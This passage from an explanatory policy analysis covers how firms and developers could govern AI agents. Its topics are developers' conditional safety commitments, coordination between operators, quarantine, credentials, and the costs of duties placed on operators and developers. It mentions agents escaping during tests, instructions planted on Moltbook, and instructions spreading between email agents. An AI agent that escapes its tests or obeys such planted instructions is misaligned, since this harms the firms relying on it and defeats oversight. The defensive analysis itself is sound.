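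Conditional plans can also lower standards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows the company to relax required safeguards if another developer passes a danger threshold without them. The reasoning behind such a commitment is open, but one careless developer could lead every developer with a similar commitment to relax its safeguards.

Another limit is that someone has to recognise when a plan applies. In the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had early warnings but misread them, so a plan that said "stop all tests if agents get out" would have helped only if someone had realised that agents had got out. Regular rehearsals might make this more likely, but nobody has tried the registry or measured whether it would change a developer's behaviour.

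### Coordination between operators

Small firms face a more ordinary version of the same problem, because each firm's controls cover only its own agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government, examines what happens when agents from different organisations deal with each other. It distinguishes three settings by how much common authority the agents' operators share, and identifies who can act in each. It describes gaps for policymakers but makes no policy recommendations.

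| Setting | Example in the town | Who can stop a spreading instruction |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | The bookkeeper's email agent passes work to her invoicing agent | The bookkeeper |
| Several organisations accept common rules | Firms use a mail service run by their trade association | Each firm, through filters and limited permissions; the association, through joint attack tests and monitored channels |
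| No common authority | Agents exchange ordinary email with strangers | Each firm can protect itself; wider protection needs shared systems that are still immature |

The town's ordinary email belongs in the bottom row. A trade association could move some of it up a row by running a common mail service. The association could then attach a record of origin to every message, which would help an investigator find the first compromised agent. It could also expel a firm that refused to use a filter. Expulsion would overcome the obstacle in Naghizadeh and Liu's example, where a supplier could leave the scheme and keep most of the benefit. The threat would be weaker if members kept accepting the expelled firm's ordinary email.

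Reid and colleagues doubt that voluntary restraint works when agents compete for a shared resource. If several firms' agents draw on one limited pool, a firm that holds its agent back just leaves more for the others. They conclude that the common framework must enforce limits, for example through quotas or prices. The argument doesn't apply to safeguards like Safeguard A, which needs no enforcement once every firm has it.

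Any enforcement requires knowing who each agent belongs to. Commercial suppliers can issue credentials to their own agents, but have no incentive to do so for a firm that runs its own OpenClaw agents. Reid and colleagues point to Let's Encrypt, an organisation that solved a similar problem for websites by issuing security certificates free and automatically, which became nearly universal. Nobody has found the money or authority to create a comparable issuer for agents.

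Without such credentials, a count of compliant agents means little. On Moltbook, the social network for agents, investigators traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people, roughly 90 agents each. One person could therefore supply dozens of agents to vouch for one another. Language models that summarise agents' ratings of each other also tend to give too much weight to praise and too little to criticism.

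Some of the spread these measures would prevent begins with publicly posted text. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempts to plant instructions on Moltbook in 72 hours, 60 of them duplicate posts from a single actor. Because the count is of attempts rather than successes, it shows that firms need protection from strangers but not how often agents infect each other. The controls in the analysis are plausible, and laboratory work supports several of them, but the analysis reports no trial among real firms.

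### Costs, false security and central control

Rules can cost more than the harm they prevent. In the 21-firm example, a firm with no filters around it expected to lose $677 a year. A legal duty that cost every firm $700 would leave the town worse off even if it stopped all the losses. Fixed costs also fall hardest on small operators. A $5,000 yearly audit could cost the joinery most of what its agent saves, while a developer with 100,000 customers could audit the product for five cents per customer. This is a strong reason to put the duty on the developer when it hosts the agents.

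Duties for operators make more sense when the operator controls the safeguard. For example, no developer can reverse a firm's decision to give a self-hosted agent access to its whole inbox. Even then, the rule could require only a few cheap precautions, such as updates and restricted permissions, and let the firm decide on the rest.

People can also meet a requirement on paper without improving safety. Mengesha warns that companies might file response plans that they lack the ability or intention to carry out, and that others might feel safer because of them. In Çetin and colleagues' trial, quarantined customers could restore their own connection by filling in a form about how they had fixed the problem, even if they had not fixed it. The provider withdrew this option from customers it quarantined repeatedly. A mandatory approval step for outgoing email could fail in the same way if staff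 approve everything.

A regulator or trade association could reduce this problem by sending harmless test instructions to agents and counting how many agents obey, instead of asking firms whether they have a filter. The tester would have to vary the instructions, or suppliers would train their filters to recognise them.

The measures with the best evidence also give the most power to central suppliers. A developer that can suspend a compromised agent can also suspend a healthy one by mistake, which could disrupt the wholesaler's business. The internet provider limited this danger by leaving online banking and webmail open to quarantined customers, letting them appeal to its staff, and releasing everybody after 30 days. Developers could offer similar protections before they get the power to cut off a firm's correspondence.

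Dependence on one supplier also creates a bargaining problem. Naghizadeh and Liu simulate a group whose safety depends mainly on one member's effort, and neither of the two payment schemes they test can keep everyone willing to join without outside money. A town that relies on one developer may have to accept whatever level of protection that developer chooses to sell. Common standards for identity and messages would make switching easier, but Reid and colleagues warn that suppliers may adopt incompatible ones. A bookkeeper who changed supplier could then lose the credentials and good record that her clients' agents use to recognise her agent.
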